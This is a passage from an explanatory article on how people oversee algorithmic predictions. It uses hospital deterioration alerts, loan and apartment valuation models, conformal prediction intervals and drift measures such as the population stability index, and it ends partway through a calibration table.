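# Human oversight of algorithmic predictions: how a responsible person checks whether a model can still be believed

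## What does the person who oversees a prediction model do?

Human oversight of algorithmic predictions means checking the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model and stepping in when one should not be believed. A model might predict a borrower's risk of default, next month's demand for a product, the diagnosis behind a scan, or the grade a pupil would have earned. Organisations that act on such predictions usually make someone responsible for questioning them. This overseer may be a nurse, a loan officer or a data analyst, and may hold the duty alone or share it.

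### An alert on a hospital ward

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, uses a model to identify patients who are about to get worse. Every hour, the software uses each ward patient's laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and time in hospital to compute the probability that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the probability reaches 8%, an alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. The nurse reads the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's physician. The physician decides whether to believe the prediction enough to change the treatment, and can start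 a rescue protocol, ask for an urgent palliative consultation, or both.

A prediction is the model's estimate of something not yet known, here the chance of deterioration. The software expresses that estimate as a score, on a scale that can mislead. At Kaiser, a score of 5 stood for a risk of 8% or more. The Epic Deterioration Index, a similar model from the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives scores from 0 to 100 that are not percentages, though they look like them. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) compared the index with observed risk and found that it appears to overestimate risk when read as a probability.

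People choose the threshold, which is the score at which somebody gets an alert. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes figures from the Yale New Haven hospitals that show the trade-off. At a threshold of 41, the Epic index flagged 50% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, and 6% of its alerts were correct. At 54, it flagged only 24% of them, but 14% of its alerts were correct. Kaiser's threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations, so the model would not have alerted the remote nurse to about half of the patients who got worse.

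The outcome is what actually happened, and the base rate is how common the predicted event is. In the data Kaiser used to build its model, patients deteriorated in 19,153 of 649,418 hospital stays, or about 3%. An 8% risk is high by comparison, especially because it covers only 12 hours, while the 3% covers a whole stay.

Base rates also differ a great deal between places, so the same score can deserve more belief in one place than in another. For the Epic index, the validation studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed report rates from 2.5% among general admissions at one hospital to 26.3% in a group of COVID-19 patients at another. Suppose that in both groups the model flags half of the patients who will deteriorate and 9% of those who will not. About one alert in eight would be right among the general admissions, and about two in three among the COVID-19 patients.

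Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If Kaiser's model is well calibrated, patients deteriorate about 8 times in every 100 that it gives an 8% risk. One patient who stays well does not refute the prediction, so it is a little awkward to call a prediction "wrong". People usually judge the alert instead, because it is a yes or no. An alert is right if the patient deteriorates within the window and wrong if not. A clinician who acts on a wrong alert may still have acted sensibly, given what anyone could know at the time.

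An override is a decision to replace or set aside the model's prediction in a particular case. Two rates measure how well an overseer does this. The hit rate is the share of wrong predictions that the overseer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of right predictions that the overseer overrides. Of 100 alerts at the higher Yale threshold, 14 are right and 86 are wrong. If a nurse set aside 60 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones, the nurse's hit rate would be 70% and the false alarm rate 14%. A colleague who ignored every alert would be correct 86 times in 100 and have a hit rate of 100%, but the false alarm rate would also be 100%, and 14 patients in danger would get no help from the programme. Neither rate means much without the other. Both measure the overseer's decisions, whereas the 49% above measures the model.

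### Is this prediction credible, and is the model still credible?

A nurse who receives an alert has to judge one prediction about one patient. At Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, a comparable model sends the nurse a page with the patient's record number, the bed, the time of the calculation and the statement that the patient "is at HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours". The page gives no reason for the prediction. According to an April 2026 update from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the nurse at Duke Raleigh Hospital reviews the chart and then briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. The nurse calls a rapid response if the patient is actively deteriorating, or notifies the physician on call and the bedside nurse if there is a lesser concern.

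The nurse mainly contributes information that the model lacks. Somebody may have entered a blood pressure incorrectly, or the patient may be breathing fast after walking back from the bathroom. The nurse can find this out at the bedside in a minute.

Judging whether the model as a whole still deserves use requires a large set of past predictions, each paired with its outcome, because one patient's case cannot settle the question. Duke ran such a comparison over all of 2024, before the model went live in May 2025. For Duke Regional Hospital, where the model had not yet launched, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation compared the 119 notifications the model logged from January to March 2026 with nurse consultations, rapid-response calls, cardiac arrests, intensive-care transfers and deaths. It planned to set thresholds specific to that hospital based on the results and the number of alerts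 the nurses could handle.

Local checks of this kind matter because a model with a good reputation may be less accurate in a new setting. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside validation studies of Epic's models and pooled the results for each model that had more than one study. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above a patient who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the pooled result was 0.65. The deterioration index averaged 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80, but ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 among surgical patients at one of the Yale hospitals.

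Even an attentive nurse would probably take a long time to notice a model's decline unaided, because a declining model still makes many sensible predictions. Suppose that a nurse receives nine alerts a day and the share that are right falls from 14% to 10%. The average number of right alerts then falls from 1.3 a day to 0.9. The nurse also sees only the patients the model flags and learns little about those it misses. Treatment makes the record harder to interpret, since a patient whom the team rescues in time may later look like one who was never in danger. The work of judging the model therefore tends to go to an analyst or a safety officer with access to the whole record. But that person won't catch the mistyped blood pressure in bed 12, which can lead even a model that is accurate on average to make a silly prediction.

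### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that covers both kinds of work. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention, and is often shared among several people. It is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

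"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to appoint people to the task, train them and give them a place in its structure. Kaiser did this rather thoroughly when it expanded the programme beyond two pilot hospitals. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, recounts that Kaiser took the scores off the ward clinicians' dashboards and set up a dedicated remote team. The rapid-response nurses at the hospitals had no regular patients of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) says that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so less risky uses can do with less, but that it should always be clearly defined and documented.

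In this account, monitoring is a signal detection task, which is why it is described with hit rates and false alarm rates. The overseer gathers cues until they justify stepping in, so the cues must be available and the overseer must notice them and read them correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a helpful action that is still possible in the time left. For example, a nurse who monitors the model well and comes to doubt it still provides no oversight if she cannot reach a physician.

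Reduced harm is the right test in principle, but it is hard to apply to the checking alone. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme with patients at other hospitals who would have triggered an alert. After adjustment, the first group had a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* reports a similar gain from 11 New Jersey hospitals that used the Epic index. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. There, alerts went straight to the rapid-response teams, without a remote nurse reading the chart first. The two studies used different models and designs, so the difference between their results does not isolate the effect of the nurse's review. Both measure a whole programme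 of alerts, training and faster response, and the New Jersey researchers credit the combination. Neither shows how many deaths were prevented by people checking the model's predictions.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, using the example of a tool that checks head scans for bleeding.

- In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects or overrides the tool's output for a particular patient before it does harm.
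- In the systemic layer, people watch results over many patients and change the tool or the way the hospital uses it. A clinical safety officer looks for drift, meaning a change in the data, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes the model less accurate over time. A committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.
- In the compliance layer, an officer checks the use of the tool against regulations and contracts, and can require the hospital to have the model retrained.

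The overseer's first question belongs mainly to the real-time layer and the second to the systemic layer. The layers are roles, so one radiologist can use the tool, override it and report a suspicious pattern to the people who maintain it. Reporting matters a good deal because a run of odd overrides on the ward may be the systemic layer's earliest sign of trouble.

The same framework distinguishes three levels of success, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when the records system goes down and the nurses have to assess risk by hand. Error detection means that the overseer recognises a bad output while the system appears to be working normally, and decides whether to override it. Synergy means that the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged well enough that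 the person and model together do better than either would alone. Error detection needs a high hit rate, and synergy also needs a low false alarm rate.

### Approving, watching for exceptions, reviewing the aggregate

Overseers also differ in their role in the decision. Asking what happens if the overseer does nothing is the quickest way to identify that role.

A person who must approve every case is "in the loop", because the prediction has no effect without their approval. Kaiser's physicians are in this position, since an alert alone does not move a patient to intensive care. A person who watches for exceptions is "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines this position by its causal structure, in which the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. An example would be a loan officer who scans a list of small loans that software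 grants automatically and stops the occasional one. A person who reviews aggregate results looks at many predictions together once their outcomes are known, as Duke does when it compares notifications with outcomes. This review can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but it comes too late to help the patients whose outcomes make up the data.

Sources use different terms for the overseer's role. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "on the loop" only for low-risk systems and adds a "human in command", who has final authority over the system even when it runs autonomously. Because the terms vary, what a person can stop is a better guide to their role than the label.

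People's role within one programme can also depend on the type of error. At Kaiser, clinicians examine every alert, but nobody in the programme looks at a prediction when the patient's score stays under the threshold, because no alert goes out. Ward staff may notice for themselves that the patient is getting worse, but within the programme only an aggregate review would show that the model had missed the case.

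A monitor who watches for exceptions may look carefully at a case and deliberately not intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* raises the question of how to assess this but leaves it to a separate, normative analysis. The decision is the same as if the monitor had not looked, so nobody can later tell the difference unless the monitor records what they looked at and why they let it pass.

Overseers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it lowers the hit rate. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative, and it raises the false alarm rate. A count of overrides will not reveal either failure, because a month with few overrides could mean that a nurse has stopped reading the charts or that the model has been right.

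## How can an overseer judge whether a single prediction is credible?

An overseer who doubts a prediction usually has only a few minutes to check it and must rely on what can be seen now, because the outcome has not yet occurred. A sensible order is to check the input values first, then whether the case resembles those in the training data. The overseer next compares the prediction with the base rate for similar cases, looks for decisive facts that the model lacks, tries a second model or a simple rule, and finally reads the model's reported uncertainty. The inputs come first because an error there makes every later comparison pointless and is often the quickest problem to find.

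In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used linear models to predict apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side from features such as floor area. The models add $350,000 for every bathroom. They price one apartment in the experiment, which has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, far too high. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but it is hard to imagine a buyer paying an extra $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms of a one-bedroom apartment. Suppose a mortgage lender uses such a model, and an employee has to decide whether to believe this valuation.

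### Inputs and familiarity

The employee should first check whether the apartment really has three bathrooms. If somebody typed 3 instead of 1, correcting it lowers the valuation by $700,000 and the check is over. Other input errors are harder to see. Some software fills a blank field with an average, so a missing laboratory result can look like a normal one. A value may be out of date, such as an applicant's income from before they lost a job, or it may be in pounds where the model expects kilograms. Comparing the inputs with the original documents will catch many of these errors, and rerunning the model with the corrected value shows whether the error mattered. A wrong value that looks plausible will probably go unnoticed, and the prediction can be wrong even when the inputs are correct.

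A theoretical analysis supports spending time on this step. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) studies what happens when a person sets upper and lower limits on an algorithm's output. If the algorithm has plenty of clean data and its model has the right form, the person's knowledge would have to be implausibly precise to improve the result. Human knowledge helps more when the data contain errors or contamination, or when the model has the wrong form.

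If the three bathrooms are real, the employee needs to know whether the training data contain anything similar. They almost certainly don't, because the researchers invented the apartment after failing to find one in their data that was strange enough for their purpose. The model estimated the value of a bathroom from apartments where extra bathrooms mostly come with extra bedrooms, then applied that value to an apartment that doesn't fit the pattern. A simple range check would miss the problem, because one bedroom and three bathrooms are each ordinary and only the combination is odd. An overseer can look up the few training cases closest to the new one, or rely on software that flags unusual combinations.

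An overseer has reason to be cautious when a case is unfamiliar, though the prediction may still be right. A prediction can also be wrong for a case that looks familiar, if the case differs from the others in a way that nobody recorded.

### Base rates and false alarms

The employee can next compare the valuation with what similar apartments usually sell for, in this case nearby one-bedrooms of about 700 square feet. If the valuation is twice as high, something specific should explain the difference. The employee has to judge which apartments count as similar, and a narrower definition leaves fewer sales to compare.

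For events that either happen or don't, the base rate can make a credible prediction look wrong. Suppose 1% of people in a screening programme have a disease. The model raises an alarm for 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, the results would be as follows.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
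|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or about 14%, the same share as at the higher of the two Yale thresholds for the Epic index. The share is low because the healthy group is so large that 5% of it far outnumbers 80% of the sick group. An overseer who follows up seven alarms will find about one real case, and the six false ones don't indicate that the model is broken. If the cases are independent, ten false alarms in a row would happen about 22% of the time. Thirty in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so an overseer who saw that would have good reason to call an analyst.

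The alarm is still informative because it raises a person's estimated risk of having the disease from 1% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2%. The overseer therefore has to decide whether a 14% risk justifies a further test, which depends on what the test costs and how bad it would be to miss the disease.

An overseer cannot tell from base rates whether this particular person is one of the 80. A model is useful because it identifies cases that depart from the average, so an overseer who rejected every unusual prediction would gain little from it.

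### Facts that the model lacks

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good reason to set a prediction aside. An equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would set the prediction aside, because the equation has no variable for broken legs.

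The example works because the fact is certain, the equation doesn't include it, and it nearly determines the outcome by itself. In the lender's case, a fire that gutted the apartment last week would meet the same conditions. The employee's feeling that the street is "going downhill" is too vague, and recent sale prices may already reflect it. Overseers can easily count a fact twice in this way. For example, a nurse who raises a risk estimate because the patient is 85 adds no new information if age is already an input.

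Meehl is better known for arguing that people rarely improve on formulas. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 136 studies that compared the two, of which at most 5% favoured the clinician. The philosophers Bishop and Trout point out that the people in such comparisons often had more information than the formula. The extra information was evidently not enough to make them more accurate. Almost every case has special features, but most of these have little effect on the outcome. An overseer can usefully ask whether colleagues who had not seen the prediction would agree that a particular feature decides the outcome, and in which direction. Whether acting on such doubts improves results overall is a separate, empirical question.

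The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects overseers to do this kind of thinking. In *Task 5*, its guidance on preparing staff to use AI systems, the ICO tells organisations to train people to apply a model's results to the individual case instead of uniformly, because the results come from correlations across a population and do not refer to one person's actual circumstances. That is true of every case, so it cannot be a reason to doubt any particular prediction. The instruction is easiest to reconcile with the 136 studies if overseers correct a prediction only when they find something close to a broken leg.

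### A second model or a simple rule

The employee could also multiply the floor area by the local price per square foot. If the result is far below the model's valuation, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The employee would not yet know which, but would have a reason to check the details behind the valuation, in this case the number of bathrooms.

Agreement is harder to interpret because its value depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. In the screening example, suppose a second test has the same sensitivity and specificity and errs independently of the first. It would also raise an alarm for 64 of the 80 sick people and about 25 of the 495 healthy ones, so about 72% of the people flagged by both tests would be sick. If the second test made exactly the same errors as the first, that share would stay at 14%.

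Two models can agree on a wrong prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had one model with two features and another with eight, and they deliberately gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights in both. As a result, both models gave the same excessive price for the three-bathroom apartment. In practice the overlap is less obvious, but two models trained on the same data can easily miss the same things. A rough rule based on different information, such as what the apartment next door sold for last month, may be a better check than a second sophisticated model.

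### Reading the stated uncertainty

A valuation of $900,000 is more credible if the model is usually within $20,000 than if it is often off by $300,000. In the same guidance, the ICO wants training to give staff a clear understanding of confidence intervals and error bars. To use them, an overseer needs to know where the numbers come from.

Conformal prediction is a way of putting an interval around the output of any model, using the errors the model has made before. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version known as split conformal prediction. It works like this:

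1. Take n past cases that played no part in fitting the model. For each one, compute the error, meaning the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share of intervals that should contain the outcome, 1 − α. For 80%, α is 0.2.
4. Compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. Let q be the k-th smallest error.
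5. For a new case x with prediction f(x), report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose the lender has ten past sales, and the model's errors on them, in thousands of dollars, were 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 80, 90, 120, 150 and 400. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth smallest error is $150,000, so a new valuation of $900,000 gets an interval from $750,000 to $1,050,000.

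The formula uses n + 1 because the new case counts too. Together with the ten old errors, the new error makes eleven. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 11. The chance that it is among the nine smallest is 9/11, or about 82%, which meets the target. Taking the eighth smallest error, which looks natural because 8 is 80% of 10, would give only 8/11, or 73%. The general guarantee, where y is the outcome of the new case, is

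P( f(x) − q ≤ y ≤ f(x) + q ) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any model and any number of past cases, but a bad model gets wide intervals. With these ten sales, 90% coverage would require using the largest error, which gives an interval of $400,000 either way. For 95% coverage, k would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

The method also works for categories such as diagnoses. Each possible answer gets a score for how badly it fits, often 1 minus the model's probability for it, and past cases determine the cutoff. The output is the set of answers that score at or below the cutoff, and a larger set means more uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that these sets improved people's decisions in a pre-registered experiment on accuracy and speed. The experiment compared two kinds of set with equal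 coverage, so neither kind had the advantage of containing the right answer more often.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a prediction set does not measure how credible each answer in it is. A doctor who sees "melanoma or psoriasis" still has to choose what to do, and might reasonably act on melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, because missing melanoma is more harmful.

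### What an interval does not guarantee

Coverage is an average over many cases. Hullman and colleagues observe that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. In the simple version above, every valuation gets the same margin of $150,000 either way, including the one for the apartment with three bathrooms. The lender's intervals can be right 80% of the time overall and still be usually wrong for odd apartments, provided odd apartments are rare. Other ways of scoring the errors produce wider intervals for harder cases, but no method can guarantee the coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the data.

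The average can also hide differences between groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans answered a question about the impact of AI on a five-point scale. With their strongest model and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the actual answer 90.5% of the time. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data and compared coverage across 12 groups defined by race and education. Within a split, the best-covered and worst-covered groups differed by 13.5 percentage points on average. Some of that gap is probably noise from small groups, since each group's average coverage over all the splits ranged only from 86.7%, for Black college graduates, to 92.3%.

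Setting a separate cutoff for each group, the obvious remedy, widened the average gap to 14.7 points, because the smallest group had only 32 cases for setting its cutoff. The sets also contained an average of 3.2 of the five possible answers, so an overseer would have learned little from most of them.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution. A random sample from one stable population satisfies this assumption, but drift violates it. If prices start to swing more after the lender collects its ten errors, new errors will tend to be among the largest, and the intervals will be too narrow. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses the method to put ranges around predicted doses in radiotherapy planning, and its guarantee likewise requires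 future patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients.

Coverage can fall far below its target when the assumption fails. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later records. The target was 90%, but actual coverage ranged from 12% to 100%. Between validation and testing, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another, so an overseer who knew only that there had been a pandemic could not have told which intervals to distrust.

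A change in the mix of cases can be enough to make coverage fail. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage held on test images that resembled the training data, but failed after the researchers resampled the same images to change how common each disease was. They recommend collecting new calibration data for each place where a hospital uses the model.

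The most awkward failure for an overseer is a wrong prediction that looks certain. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested chronic kidney disease models on a second dataset with a different patient population. Coverage fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. One model still gave a single answer for every patient, which is normally a sign of certainty, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong. Nothing in an individual output would have revealed this. A narrow interval is therefore reassuring only if the case has passed the familiarity check and someone has recently compared the model's intervals with outcomes.

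### Does it help to see how the model works?

In the best-known test of whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes, those who could see inside were worse at catching them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 laypeople recruited online. Participants saw an apartment's features and the model's prediction of its price, then gave their own estimate. The first experiment varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see the weight on each feature or only the prediction. The predictions were the same in all these groups, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

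People who saw the transparent two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave much the same results.

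The researchers suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from how strange the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly. Some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so they did not have to notice this themselves. They corrected the price more than the others did, and the model's transparency no longer made a significant difference among them. The participants were laypeople looking at one kind of linear model, so the result may not carry over to experts, but it shows that understanding a model and noticing its errors are separate skills.

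Language models can explain a prediction in ordinary sentences, which makes for a different test. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments in all. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked unaided. The others received advice from GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, in one of three formats:

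- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list. Neither of the other two formats gave a statistically significant improvement over working unaided.

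Part of the advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with that format, 75% with the bare diagnosis and 65% with the first item on the list. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where the advice made the most difference.

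The figures for wrong advice matter most to an overseer. Radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis about 70% of the time with the step-by-step account and 69% to 75% of the time with the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the brief text beside it was correct. The full explanation therefore did not help them catch more wrong diagnoses than almost no explanation did. It may have reduced false alarms, since they rejected 6% to 9% of right diagnoses with the step-by-step account and 10% to 19% with the bare one. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but their figures support this mainly in comparison with the list. The rates for wrong diagnoses are also based on very few cases, between four and seven of the 20 depending on the format.

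The list did harm. Radiologists who saw it departed from a wrong first choice only 20% to 37% of the time. The researchers suggest that five named options seem complete, so the physician stops considering anything else. Prediction sets could have the same effect, although GPT-4's list came with no coverage guarantee and always had five items, however certain the case.

A step-by-step account at least gives the overseer claims to check. If it mentions a lesion in the left lobe, the radiologist can look for one. In this experiment, a wrong diagnosis never came with a correct step-by-step explanation, so there was always an error to find. But Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A radiologist who finds no fault in the account has checked an argument for the diagnosis, and should still look at the scan for findings the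 account leaves out.

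## How can an overseer tell that a whole model has become unreliable?

An analyst judging a whole model can see its inputs and scores immediately. Outcomes may take hours to arrive on a hospital ward and a year or more at a lender, so the analyst has to do some of the checking before anyone knows which predictions were right. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

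### Four causes of decline

A lender may use a model to predict the chance that a borrower will default within a year. If the lender starts to attract different people, for instance through a phone app that younger borrowers prefer, the model has to predict for a group that made up little of its training data. Some groups are also harder to predict than others. The first version of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. The model could therefore become less accurate at a hospital that opens a cancer ward, even though the model itself has not changed.

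The relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the population stays the same. If interest rates double, people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers will probably default more often, even though their application forms look normal.

A model can also become unreliable because its data pipeline breaks. If a supplier starts to report monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, every applicant will appear to earn about a twelfth of their real income. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice and laboratory equipment among the reasons why models degrade in hospitals.

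Finally, people's use of the model can change the outcomes. Suppose the lender offers easier terms to borrowers with high risk scores, and this keeps some of them from defaulting. The model may have been right that they would otherwise have defaulted, but its predictions will look like false alarms in the record.

The right response depends on the cause. If a data feed is broken, someone has to repair it, and retraining the model on the faulty data would build the fault into the model. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model may need to be replaced or recalibrated, which means rescaling its probabilities to match observed frequencies. If successful interventions explain the apparent decline, the model may need no change. For banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also mentions overlays, standing adjustments that people add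 to many or all of a model's outputs. Adding two percentage points to every predicted default risk is quick, but it makes the predictions less accurate for any borrowers whose risk the model already predicts correctly.

### Before the outcomes arrive

An analyst can find many pipeline faults by tracking how many predictions the model makes each day, how many inputs are blank or outside their usual range, and what share of scores exceeds the alert threshold. If a field that is normally blank for 2% of applicants is blank for 40% one day, the cause is probably a fault in the pipeline rather than a change in the applicants.

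Missing inputs can make a model much less useful without changing the usual accuracy figures. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its revised sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied that rule and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the laboratory there became slower, more patients would go without a usable prediction, but an accuracy figure that excludes them could stay the same.

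To detect a change in the population, lenders commonly use the population stability index. An analyst divides past cases into groups, for example by score, and compares each group's expected share with its actual share among new cases:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose the lender set its score bands so that each held a quarter of past applicants, and new applicants are distributed as follows.

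| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Lower middle | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Upper middle | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest risk | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.228 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every contribution is positive or zero and a gain in one band cannot cancel a loss in another.

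*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary thresholds, which it credits to Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 up to 0.25 means a small change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The lender's 0.23 therefore counts as a small change, even though the share of applicants in the highest-risk band has grown from a quarter to two fifths.

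These thresholds have a weak basis. The same review cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that the value needed for statistical significance depends on the number of cases and the number of groups, whereas the thresholds are fixed regardless of either. If the population has not changed and the expected shares are exact, the index times the number of cases roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With 100 new applicants, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about 2% of the time if there were four groups, and more than a third of the time if there were ten. With 10,000 applicants in four groups, chance would rarely produce even 0.001, so an index of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a change, even though it counts as negligible on the customary scale. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one population and not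 in the other, which can easily happen when a lender introduces a new type of loan.

Even a real shift in the mix of applicants may not make the model less accurate. Suppose the four bands have default rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, as the model predicts. The average default rate would be 3.75% for the old mix of applicants and 4.9% for the new one. The lender faces more defaults, but the model has predicted them correctly. An overseer has a worse problem if interest rates push up defaults in every band while the mix of applicants stays the same, because the model then predicts too few defaults but the index is zero.

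Individual predictions can also provide early warning. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a method that flags when confidence in a clinical tool's output is low. A rise in the share of flagged outputs would give an analyst reason to investigate before any outcomes are known.

### Once the outcomes arrive

The simplest comparison divides the number of events observed by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted too few events. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a test of two versions of a model on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The ratios were 1.4 and 1.5, so the versions predicted totals of about 116 and 109 cases, when 163 occurred. Both still ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84, so a doctor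 could have used either to decide whom to see first. Neither was accurate enough for telling a patient the size of the risk.

The ratio of observed to expected events varies more by chance when few events are expected. A well-calibrated model will often produce a ratio anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4 with 25 expected events, but this range narrows to about 0.9 to 1.1 with 400.

A good overall ratio can also hide errors that cancel out, so an analyst should calculate the ratio separately for each band of predicted risk. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans to its new mix of applicants and waits a year.

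| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 80 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 140 | 1.2 |
| 8% | 4,000 | 320 | 240 | 0.75 |
| All | 10,000 | 490 | 490 | 1.0 |

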